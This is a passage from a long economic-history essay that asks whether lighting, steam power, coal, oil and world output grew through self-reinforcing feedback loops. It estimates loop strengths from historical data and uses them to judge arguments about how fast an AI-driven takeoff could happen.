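| 1750 | 13,690 | 29 | – |
| 1800 | 6,630 | 36 | 48 years |
| 1850 | 1,175 | 190 | 20 years |
| 1900 | 276 | 500 | 24 years |
| 1950 | 10 | 11,600 | 10 years |
| 2000 | 1.7 | 25,000 | 20 years |

The British and Nordhaus series agree well over the whole period. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson's study of lighting, light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, while output per person had risen 15-fold, so light became more than 45,000 times cheaper relative to income. Lamps improved about 700-fold in the British series, close to Nordhaus's figure, while the price of lighting fuel fell only about sixfold.

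A newer version of the series, Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026), puts the price at £2.15 in 2023. It adjusts for inflation with a different index and averages prices over five years, so the higher figure doesn't mean that light became more expensive after 2000.

The British figures show no steady acceleration. The halving time for the cost of lighting fell to about 10 years as electricity replaced gas, then returned to about 20, whereas a loop strength above 1 should have kept shortening it. Average lamp efficiency rose 23-fold between 1900 and 1950 but only about twofold in the next half-century. Fouquet and Pearson warn of wide margins of error before the mid-nineteenth century, but the slowdown after 1950 is in the better-documented part of the record.

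LEDs then produced another burst of improvement. The best devices turned 5.8 per cent of electrical energy into useful light in 2002 and 38.7 per cent in 2020, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Performance Improvements and Cost Reductions* (Weinold, Kolesnikov and Anadon). That is a doubling about every six and a half years. Improvement now seems to be slowing, as the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* concludes. More than half of the lamps on the European Union's product register still produce less than 110 lumens per watt, while the best products on sale reach about 230. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) cites a limit of 408 lumens per watt for white light that shows colours well, which leaves the best products room for less than one more doubling.

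### Did better light help to make better light?

Better lamps could have sped up progress in lighting even if they helped people invent the next lamp only slightly. Neither Nordhaus's series nor the British one includes the number of people who worked on lighting, which rules out the kind of calculation that Bloom and colleagues made for chips. But a rough estimate is possible for some of the ways better lamps could have helped inventors.

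Better lighting could speed up discovery most directly by giving inventors more time to work. Tsao and colleagues note that artificial light extends the productive day into the evening. A generous assumption is that better lamps allowed every inventor to work 12 hours a day instead of eight. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, this 50 per cent increase in research effort raises the pace of discovery by about 22 per cent. Spread over a 700-fold improvement in lamps, that gives a loop strength of only about 0.03. The gain can hardly be repeated, because a day has only 24 hours.

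Evening reading could have mattered more, since it might have created new inventors as well as giving existing ones longer hours. *Light Bulb*, a short history of the invention, credits electric light with improving conditions for learning. But education also required schools, books and parents who could do without a child's wages, and any benefit to lamp design would have come a generation later.

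Cheaper light does not seem to increase what people spend on it, so falling prices probably did not create a larger market to pay for more research. Tsao and colleagues found that, across three centuries and six continents, the use of light rose in proportion to income divided by the price of light. If the price halves, people at the same income use twice as much light and spend the same amount. By their figures, this spending was about 0.7 per cent of world output in 2005. In Fouquet and Pearson's rougher comparison, British use per person since 1750 grew only a quarter as much as expected under this rule, so light took a shrinking share of income.

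Recent trade figures also suggest that LED prices are falling. China's exports of LED light sources and lamps fell from $5.33 billion in 2023 to $4.21 billion in 2024, although the number of units rose for most products. Governments also funded LED research, but the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance reports that agencies "declared victory" around 2023 and drastically cut their support.

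Even in a market that does not grow, the maker of a better lamp can take sales from its rivals. General Electric built a highly profitable lamp business in the United States, and Reich (1992), in *Lighting the Path to Profit*, attributes its dominance to in-house development, bought patents and cartels. Thomas Edison's laboratory had grown from 12 people to more than 60 while working on the light bulb and the system around it, according to MadeHow's *Light Bulb*, and General Electric and Westinghouse later developed this way of organising research. So the lighting business did fund work to improve lighting, but the money went to more human researchers and did not come from light becoming cheaper.

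Electricity is a better example of a loop. Bulbs needed generators and wires, which gave the electric power industry an early market. As the industry grew, power became cheaper, and so did electric light. But other uses, such as factory motors, also helped the industry grow, and cheaper energy accounts for only a small part of the fall in the price of light. Even if lighting had caused the whole sixfold fall in British lighting-fuel prices, that fall would still be much smaller than the 700-fold improvement in lamps.

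The clearest feedback loop within lighting is in LED manufacturing, where high sales justified larger-scale production, which lowered costs and encouraged more sales. Weinold and colleagues estimate that the cost of making a typical LED fell by 95.5 per cent between 2002 and 2020, mainly because manufacturers cut the chips from larger wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. In their model, the number of chips per wafer rose from 851 to 26,838. Larger wafers did much less to reduce the cost of packaging each chip, which made up 60 per cent of the total by 2020, so further increases in wafer size could save little.

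### How much came from the wider economy

Almost every new kind of lamp depended on an industry that would have existed without lamps, such as coal, metallurgy or semiconductors. Experience with old lamps was also a poor guide to the new ones. The US National Academies noted that LEDs threatened established lamp makers because the technology came from semiconductors rather than bulbs. The main exception is kerosene, which was first made from coal tar, a waste product of the older gaslight industry, though gaslight itself contributed little else.

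The role of outside technology can be overstated. In a later study of LEDs from 2003 to 2020, summarised in Inside Lighting's *Six Core Insights from the LED Revolution* (2025), Weinold and colleagues attributed at least 8.5 per cent of the efficiency gains to technology from other fields. The industry's own research and production experience may explain much of the rest. Outside technology mattered far more for the quality of the light, accounting for nearly all the improvement in colour. Some of the phosphors, for example, came from cathode-ray display tubes. Other industries seem to have supplied most of the initial technology, which lighting firms then did much to improve.

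This pattern is common across technologies. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) studied almost ten million American patents from 1836 to 2017, using citations to trace which fields drew on which others. Fields that relied on fast-growing fields tended to grow quickly themselves. Including these links improved forecasts of patenting by 20 per cent on average, even without information about how the other fields would grow.

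The model also gives a rough loop strength for the whole network. If all the knowledge a field draws on, including its own, increases by one per cent, the field produces new knowledge about 0.85 to 0.94 per cent faster. Even the higher estimate is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and the true figure may be lower, because a boom that lifted many fields at once could make the links between them look stronger than they are.

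## Fuels and transport: coal, steam, railways and oil

Steam is a stronger case than lighting for the premise that past technologies compounded through feedback, since better lamps did little to help anyone make the next lamp. Steam engines first drained the mines that produced their fuel, and later helped make the iron and carry the coal that engine builders needed.

### How coal, iron and steam helped one another

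Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. A boiler filled a cylinder with steam while a weight at the far end of a rocking beam pulled the piston up. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down and worked the pump. Because every stroke heated and then cooled the same cylinder, the engine burned a great deal of coal.

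Early steam engines wasted fuel, but this hardly mattered at a coal mine. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, quotes an engineer who observed in 1744 that collieries ran their engines on refuse coal they could not have sold. Devereaux, in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, argues that almost nowhere except Britain had a use for such a wasteful machine. The British had cleared most of their forests and turned to coal for heat. By the late 1600s they had used up the seams near the surface and were digging deep mines that flooded. The spread of engines abroad also followed coal. According to *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, most engines were in Britain, followed by Belgium, which had the largest coal industry on the continent, and then France.

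In the usual account, better pumping gave Britain more and cheaper coal. Ironmakers had learned to smelt with coke, which is coal baked to remove impurities, so cheaper coal meant cheaper iron. Engine builders could then make cylinders from iron instead of costly brass. James Watt's more efficient engine needed a cylinder that fitted its piston closely, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied one using a machine he had developed for boring cannon. In 1776 one of Watt's first commercial engines began helping Wilkinson make iron by blowing air into his blast furnace.

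Railways extended the loop, because trains burned coal, ran on iron rails, and made coal and iron cheaper to move over land. Mine owners had long used horses to pull coal wagons along rails. The first locomotives worked at collieries and ironworks in the early 1800s, once engines were small and efficient enough to carry their own fuel. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track.

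All these links existed, but several were weaker than the usual account suggests. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007) used new records of coal prices and mine rents and, according to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, found no growth in the overall productivity of coal mining during the Industrial Revolution. Soft Machines thinks this has no bearing on whether coal was important. It does matter for the loop, though. Pumps let miners reach deeper coal, which was harder to extract, so the engine may have kept coal from getting more expensive rather than made it cheaper. That would be the drag in Jones's model, in which progress gets harder as people use up the easy opportunities.

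According to an estimate cited by Soft Machines, engines also used only a tenth of England's coal output by 1800, and heat for homes and industry drove most of the early demand. Coal did not depend on railways to reach its buyers either. In *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842*, Allen found substantial productivity growth in moving coal by sea, river, canal and road. Even in the early 1860s, trains delivered barely 30 per cent of London's coal.

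### Engine efficiency from Newcomen to Cornwall

Engineers rated a pumping engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Duty can be converted into the coal an engine burns per horsepower-hour, the work that one horsepower does in an hour. The table combines figures from Allen's lecture, Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) and William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844).

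| Engine | Duty (millions) | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engine, 1727 | 3.8 | 44 |
| Average of 15 engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 30 |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Watt engine, early version | 18 | 9 |
| Watt engine, mature version | 26 | 6 |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | over 50 | about 3 |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 | under 2 |

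The engineer Smeaton nearly doubled the work Newcomen's engine did per pound of coal without using any new principle. He built a small model and varied its parts one at a time until he found the best combination. Watt's 1769 patent covered a separate condenser, a cold chamber into which the steam escaped, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. When Smeaton tested a Watt engine, it burned 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, half as much as his own best engine, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018).

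According to Allen, pumping engines burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 and 3 pounds in 1847. Coal use therefore halved about every 31 years on average, more slowly than the price of light fell in nineteenth-century Britain.

The later part of this improvement came from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall. Cornish mines had to import coal by sea from Wales, so their owners cared more about saving fuel than colliery owners did. They bought 49 pumping engines from Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton between 1777 and 1801, and paid a yearly fee equal to a third of what they saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. The owners came to resent the fee. Watt's patent was broad, and the partners refused to license it to Cornish engineers who had made their own improvements. Jonathan Hornblower, for example, had designed a two-cylinder engine in 1781 but could not develop it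 freely. Nuvolari concludes that the patent seriously slowed innovation.

Progress did not resume as soon as the patent expired in 1800, because the mine owners neglected their engines once they no longer had to pay the fees. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design, operating procedure and duty of each engine. A year later Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and left others free to copy it. Cornish engineers learned to admit high-pressure steam for only part of the stroke and let it expand for the rest, which got more work out of the same steam. Between 1821 and the early 1840s, the average duty in Cornwall rose from 28 million to over 50 million. Pole found the improvements so small and gradual that he could hardly say who had made which.

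The Cornish mines had unusual reasons to share what they knew. Investors typically held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mine managers hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good result in the *Reporter* helped an engineer win the next contract. No theory could predict how a new design would perform, so other people's results were the best guide available. Few Cornish engineers took out patents in this period. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent in 1698–1812 to 0.9 per cent in 1813–1852, although the county was building the most efficient engines in the country.

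Of the loops in this history, the Cornish one comes closest to a process whose output becomes its own input. Each engine produced data that other engineers could use within a month. The rapid gains lasted from about 1811 to 1846, after which returns diminished and investment in the copper mines also fell. This fits Mokyr's (2008) argument in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation* that skilled craftsmen can improve a technology in small steps, but that these improvements eventually fizzle out unless new knowledge arrives from outside.

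### How long it took to go around the loop

The dates of successive designs give a rough generation time for steam technology of 30 to 64 years. Newcomen's engine dates from 1712, Watt's first commercial engines from 1776 (64 years later) and Trevithick's Cornish engine from 1812 (36 years later). The Lancashire boiler, which made high-pressure steam worthwhile in textile mills, followed about 30 years later, in the early 1840s.

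The gaps between milestones shrank, as they would in a loop that was speeding itself up. But three intervals are too few to establish a trend, and the choice of milestones affects the result. Watt's patent probably also lengthened the middle gap. Even if the trend was real, at the end of the period each new generation of engines still took decades.

Materials contributed more to the delay than a lack of information, at least in Cornwall, where engineers could read the latest results every month. High-pressure steam needed boilers that would not burst, and ironworkers took decades to learn to make them reliably. Capital also mattered, because an engine lasted for many years and most chances to try a better design came when a mine opened or expanded. Nuvolari found that innovation in Cornwall depended heavily on how fast the mines were investing.

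Few people could build a steam engine. The Hopkin Thomas Project estimates that Newcomen built only six or seven, and that William Brown, a prolific builder near Newcastle, supervised the construction of 24 in the 20 years to 1776. Mokyr attributes much of Britain's lead to its clockmakers, instrument makers and metalworkers, who could turn an inventor's design into a working machine and reproduce it. France also had skilled craftsmen, but for decades it seemed unable to build steam engines on its own.

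Beliefs also slowed the process. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer argued in a professional journal that the duty reported from Cornwall exceeded the natural limits of steam. Engineers elsewhere in Britain mostly preferred Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s. They put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it worked. Steam had helped bring about that theory, since the puzzling efficiency of high-pressure engines was one of the practical problems scientists were trying to explain. Engines and knowledge did feed back on each other, but this took about a lifetime.

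Steam engines could not design other engines, so the loop also depended on the supply of inventors, which steam hardly affected for a long time. Allen estimates that the share of English adults who could sign their names rose from 6 per cent in 1500 to 53 per cent in 1800. He attributes the rise to trade and the growth of cities, most of which came before steam power was common. Steam also did not quickly make ordinary families rich enough to educate more children. Labourers' real wages in north-western Europe stayed roughly constant until the 1870s, and Allen remarks that the Industrial Revolution "passes through these time series without a trace". Britain's population grew quickly, but steam contributed so little to the economy before 1830 that it can't have been a major cause of the early population growth.

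### How little steam added to growth before 1830

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth in output per worker. He used growth accounting, which divides that growth among its sources. Steam could raise output per worker by giving each worker more horsepower or by making each horsepower cheaper.

British steam power illustrates the second effect. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts added the effect of having more engines and did a similar calculation for railways.

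| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

By Crafts's figures for the whole economy, British output per worker grew by only about 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and steam accounted for roughly a twentieth of that growth. Steam's effect peaked in 1850–1870, about 80 years or more after Watt's engine. Crafts calls even that peak contribution modest compared with computers and communications equipment, which added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. But *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the book on which Allen based his lecture, points out that the same estimate makes steam responsible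 for two-fifths of British productivity growth in 1850–1870, because productivity was growing slowly.

Steam had little effect at first because Britain used so little of it. In 1830 the country had 160,000 steam horsepower, no more than it got from water, and engines made up about 1.5 per cent of its capital. Steam power was also not getting cheaper. It cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Over the whole period from 1760, the cost halved about every 50 years, without adjusting for inflation, and Crafts notes that steam had no equivalent of Moore's law.

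Steam power grew at close to a steady exponential rate, so its late effect on growth does not mean that the technology itself suddenly took off. Steam horsepower doubled about every 14 years between 1760 and 1830, every 11 years between 1830 and 1870, and every 17 years after that. Part of the apparent speed-up after 1830 comes from a change in how engineers measured horsepower. Steady exponential growth from a tiny base looks negligible for decades and then looks like a surge. A loop strength of about 1 best fits this record, but outside investment drove much of the growth, so the loop's own strength was probably lower.

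*Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) is the main recent challenge to Crafts, who relied on estimates drawn partly from government factory returns. Bottomley listed every steam engine he could trace in Suffolk and found that the 1870 return had missed a large part of the county's steam power. Applying the same rate of omission to all of Britain and Ireland, he estimates that they had about 3.3 million steam horsepower in 1870, 60 per cent more than the earlier figure.

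Bottomley also objects to how economists value steam. Their calculations assume that water or wind could have done the same work at a higher cost. In London, four steam pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower moved the city's sewage. A better than average water wheel produced about 40 horsepower, and the local streams could not have driven even one that size. Where steam made something possible for the first time, an estimate based on cost savings will understate its value.

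These are good reasons to think that Crafts underestimates steam's contribution in the later nineteenth century, but they matter much less for the period before 1830. Suffolk still had only 16 documented engines in 1837, and its steam power then doubled every six or seven years. The county was agricultural and its coal was expensive, so industrial Lancashire may have been well ahead. But even tripling Crafts's figure for 1800–1830 would give only 0.06 percentage points a year.

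His estimates also leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries but that engine owners were not paid for. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850. For example, inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, although cotton mills are often associated with steam.

Bottomley's evidence does support one link in the loop, which is that cheaper transport led to more engines. Steam power in Suffolk took off before high-pressure engines were common in industry, while better coastal shipping was lowering the price of coal. The improvement in transport came from ships and docks rather than railways.

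### Kerosene, petrol and the motor car

The history of oil is often told as a similar chain, in which lamps led to refineries, refineries to petrol, and petrol to cars. Refiners separate crude oil by boiling it, and every barrel yields several products. From the 1860s, refiners wanted kerosene for lamps. Petrol, which boils off earlier and catches fire too easily to burn safely in a lamp, was a by-product. They sold some of it as a solvent and threw much of the rest away.

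The engine that gave petrol a large market originally ran on a different fuel. Nikolaus Otto's four-stroke engine of 1876 was a stationary machine that ran on the gas towns used for lighting. In 1885 Carl Benz fitted a small engine of this type to a three-wheeled vehicle and fuelled it with a light petroleum spirit that pharmacies sold for cleaning. Meanwhile, electric bulbs were starting to replace kerosene lamps. By the early 1910s, American refiners were selling more petrol than kerosene.

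After that, feedback is easy to find. The number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to more than eight million in 1920. Boiling crude oil could not supply enough petrol for them, because only part of each barrel is light enough. In 1913 Standard Oil of Indiana introduced a commercial process for cracking heavier oil into petrol with heat and pressure, which roughly doubled the yield. Oregon began to tax petrol to pay for roads in 1919, and every other state did the same within about ten years. Better roads made cars more useful, so people bought more of them, used more petrol and paid more tax.

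The earlier links owed much more to luck. Crude oil happens to yield both kerosene and petrol, and nobody developed lamps in order to produce motor fuel. Electric light would have taken kerosene's market even without the car, so refiners were lucky that a new use for their product arrived just as the old one declined. Petrol was not certain to win either, since American manufacturers built more steam and electric cars than petrol ones in 1900. The demand for better roads also began before the car, with the cyclists of the 1880s and 1890s.

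One way to tell feedback from luck is to ask whether growth at one step made the next step more likely. More cars made investment in cracking more likely, but more kerosene lamps did not make Otto more likely to improve his engine. The kerosene industry left wells, pipelines and refineries that the car industry could use, which probably helped cars spread faster, but this was a one-time inheritance rather than a repeating loop.

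Coal and steam also depended partly on luck. Devereaux points out that Britain happened to have cleared forests, plentiful coal, and a huge textile industry that needed rotary power. European states had also spent three centuries learning to make strong metal cylinders for cannon. A history of successes makes such a sequence look like momentum because it omits the sequences that stopped before producing a famous industry.

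### Horses, water wheels and tractors

Roots of Progress (2024) shows that engines replaced horses by an indirect path, although someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 might have predicted the outcome. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because trains carried goods between towns but horses still had to carry them between the station and the farm or house. According to an American agricultural census of 1860, there had been an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses", and railways tended to raise their value.

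Water power also grew alongside steam power. British water wheels supplied 70,000 horsepower in 1760, 160,000 in 1830 and 230,000 in 1870, and declined only later. Some early factories used both. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a machine that had to turn, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water uphill and let it drive a wheel.

Engine power spread to farms last. Bottomley makes a crude estimate that British farms had 560,000 horsepower of steam by 1870, including portable engines. But steam engines were never light enough for wide use in the fields, where heavy machinery damaged the soil. Powered tractors spread only in the early twentieth century, with the internal combustion engine, which produced more power for its weight and burned a liquid fuel that farmers could pump instead of shovel.

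Two centuries of better steam engines had not solved the problem, which required a different kind of engine and a fuel from a different industry. A technology can therefore keep improving on the measure its engineers care about, such as coal per horsepower-hour, and still be unsuitable for an important use because of something the measure leaves out.

Roots of Progress infers from this history that the transition to AI will probably take decades. But the examples are better evidence of how long a technology takes to reach all its uses than of how fast it can improve. Pumping engines became nearly 15 times as efficient between 1727 and 1847, long before engines were useful on most farms.

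### Feedback through prices and through people

The coal and steam loop was real, but its best-known path, through falling prices, was probably weak. On generous assumptions, pumping made up a fifth of the cost of coal, coal half the cost of iron, and iron half the cost of an engine. Making pumping 10 per cent cheaper would then make coal 2 per cent cheaper, iron 1 per cent and the next engine 0.5 per cent. Only a twentieth of the original saving would come back around the loop, far too little to sustain it, and that saving would make the next engine cheaper to build without improving its design.

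The feedback that improved the designs depended on people. As more engines were built, more engineers gained experience building them, there were more results to compare, and more owners were willing to pay for a better engine. Nobody has measured the strength of this feedback, but the Cornish record suggests that it was much stronger than the feedback through prices. It was also harder to speed up, because each round needed trained engineers, which steam engines could not supply.

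This supports the first premise, that past technologies compounded through feedback, but this kind of feedback is less useful for predicting a runaway process. It passed through mining, ironmaking, cannon boring, shipping and science, each with its own delays, and through human inventors at every stage. Fast links in one part of the loop, such as the monthly reports in Cornwall, could not make up for slow ones elsewhere.

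In a later article, *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for rapid productivity growth than for the "invention of a new method of invention". The IMF (2025) similarly describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new way of coming up with ideas. On this view, the closest historical parallel to AI is the Cornish engineers' practice of measuring, publishing and testing, rather than the engine they applied it to. That practice made each engineer more productive, but an engineer still had to read the tables and decide what to try next.

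## Whether compounding technologies sped up the whole economy

The world economy as a whole offers the strongest case for a historical FOOM. Total output has grown at an increasing rate over thousands of years, while no lamp or engine kept improving at an increasing rate for long. In *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, Crawford estimates that world output grew about 0.3 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.5 per cent from 1820 to 1950, and 3.7 per cent since then.

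Figures for earlier centuries are rough, but growth can't always have been as fast as it is now. Crawford repeats a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2 per cent a year for the previous thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. Growth must have sped up at some point, but the calculation doesn't show whether it did so gradually, as we would expect from a strong feedback loop, or in one jump.

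### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the best-known model of gradual acceleration. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which let more children survive. The population grew until income per person was back near subsistence, and the larger population then produced more inventions.

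In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, and the growth rate of the population is proportional to the growth rate of technology. Together these give

dP/dt = c·P²

where P is the population and c is a constant. The loop strength is 2, well above the threshold of 1. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long.

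Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population since one million BC. Growth averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.07 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it had reached 2 per cent. Over the whole record, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

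Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500, the order of technological development matched the order of land area exactly. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds of getting this order by chance at 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. His model also predicts only about a sixth of the population density that he records for the Americas.

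In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, partly in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a more careful model to total world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks such as epidemics. A one per cent rise in output went with a 0.55 per cent rise in the growth rate, which corresponds to a loop strength of 1.55. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could either grow enormously or collapse.

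### Growth in eras, and growth in the means of growth

The same record can also fit a series of steady stages. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models the economy as growing exponentially within each era, at a loop strength of 1, until a faster way of growing takes over. The new way starts in a small part of the economy, so it hardly affects total output at first, much as steam power grew for decades before it affected British growth.

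| Era | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Output grew more than a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another transition of this kind would make output double about every one to two weeks.

This projection rests on very few transitions, and one of them is unfinished. The 6.3 years is the doubling time that the industrial economy should eventually reach, but by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also tried a version that splits the industrial transition into two stages, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It fits the data almost as well, but under it the doubling time after the next transition could be anything from under three weeks to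 four years. The idea that growth could jump again is better supported than any particular estimate of how fast it would become.

According to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, someone who thinks growth happens in distinct eras may expect slower growth for the rest of the current era than someone who thinks growth accelerates continuously, but should also expect a sudden change when the next era begins.

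Crawford argues that growth accelerated because it improves the means of further growth, including research funds, scientific instruments, factories, transport, markets and patent offices. His main example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. The idea appears in English royal documents from 1636, but early machines bruised the grain or fell apart. By about 1800, one workman, Stevenson, had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. Machine shops set up to build steam engines then began making threshing machines, railways later carried them to distant farms, and by the mid-1800s they were common.

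Here steam helped an unrelated industry by improving workshops, a small exception to Crafts's view that such spillovers were negligible before 1850. But Crawford doesn't estimate how strong these loops were, and even many loops could have a combined strength of less than 1.

### One break instead of steady acceleration

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, offers a different reading, that growth may have followed one pattern before the Industrial Revolution and another afterwards because a barrier fell or a new feedback loop began. He leans towards this view but thinks the data are too poor to decide. Estimates of output before about 1800 mostly come from population estimates and the assumption that income per person barely changed, so the output and population series are not independent evidence. Before 200 BC, the population figures rely on archaeology.

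Even Kremer's data are ambiguous. He found no significant break at 1800 in the full series, but could find one when he left out the years after 1960. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still calls steady acceleration a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit. Evidence that growth was not exactly proportional to population would contradict the simple model but would not rule out acceleration, because any loop strength above 1 produces it.

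Garfinkel's better evidence is about where growth sped up and what caused it. China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain in the eighteenth century, yet its technology hardly advanced while Britain's took off. Kremer can partly answer this: ideas spread, so his model describes the whole world and does not predict that populous countries will lead. But that doesn't explain why the takeoff started in Britain. The sources of growth also seem to have changed. Before 1800, China grew mainly through new crops, reclaimed land and wider trade, and better machines played a small part.

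Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the research equation), reach the same conclusion and add that professional forecasts fit a straight line better than an exponential. Between these increases, the loop strength is 0. Total output can still grow faster than productivity because population and capital also grow, but the finding counts against the view that technology itself has been compounding.

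But a visible break does not prove that the underlying process changed. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which people invent new goods by altering an existing one or combining up to four. Each possible combination has a small, fixed chance of working. Ten goods can form 210 sets of four, while a hundred can form almost four million. The variety of goods therefore grows slowly for thousands of years and then very quickly. Simulations that start with 50 or 88 kinds of goods in the year 1 roughly reproduce the history of world output. Koppl and colleagues conclude that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere, and that its happening in Britain was largely an accident.

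The model's settings were chosen to match that history, so the good fit is weak evidence for the model. The model also has nothing to stop the explosion. As the number of goods rises, the loop strength approaches 4, far above anything in the modern record. The model also assumes that people can try combinations as fast as the number of combinations grows, but the supply of inventors may have been the real limit.

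### Coal and the escape from land

Land is a good candidate for the barrier that fell. Before the nineteenth century, people got food, firewood, fibre and animal feed from it, so a growing population meant less land per worker and lower wages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated this effect for England in a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell. Between 1750 and 1800, the population grew by about 45 per cent. In medieval times that would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but this time they stagnated. Land rents should have risen sharply but stayed almost flat, so the economy must have come to depend less on land.

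Coal is the obvious reason, because a mine takes up far less land than a forest that yields the same heat. A 2026 argument based on these estimates is that the shift away from land would have been enough to cause the surge in growth, even without other gains in productivity. Coal burned for heat fits the dates better than steam power, the cause given in that argument, because engines used so little coal in 1800.

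If this account is right, the Industrial Revolution did more than speed up the old process. The economy had depended on land, which it could barely increase, and it began to use coal, which it could mine in growing quantities. The closest parallel for AI would be a switch from human labour, which also grows slowly, to machines. That would weaken the premise that only the speed differs, but it would not make a fast takeoff less likely.

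### Why the acceleration stopped around 1960

The long acceleration in world output ended around 1960. Kremer's full model explains why. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person begins to rise. Richer parents eventually have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on educating each child. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.8 per cent by the 1980s.

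Higher output no longer led to many more people, so it no longer automatically led to many more inventors. It still led to more machines, which did much of the work that extra people would once have done, but those machines couldn't invent better ones. Rich countries partly compensated by training a larger share of their people as researchers, as the chip industry did. This can keep growth steady for a long time, but the share can't rise forever.

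The date of 1960 fits the world better than it fits the richest countries. According to Roodman, American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with little sign of acceleration, and population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Part of the world's later acceleration came from poorer countries catching up. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) puts the end much earlier, arguing that the Industrial Revolution was the singularity (the point at which runaway technological change transforms human life) and that it was over by the end of 1918.

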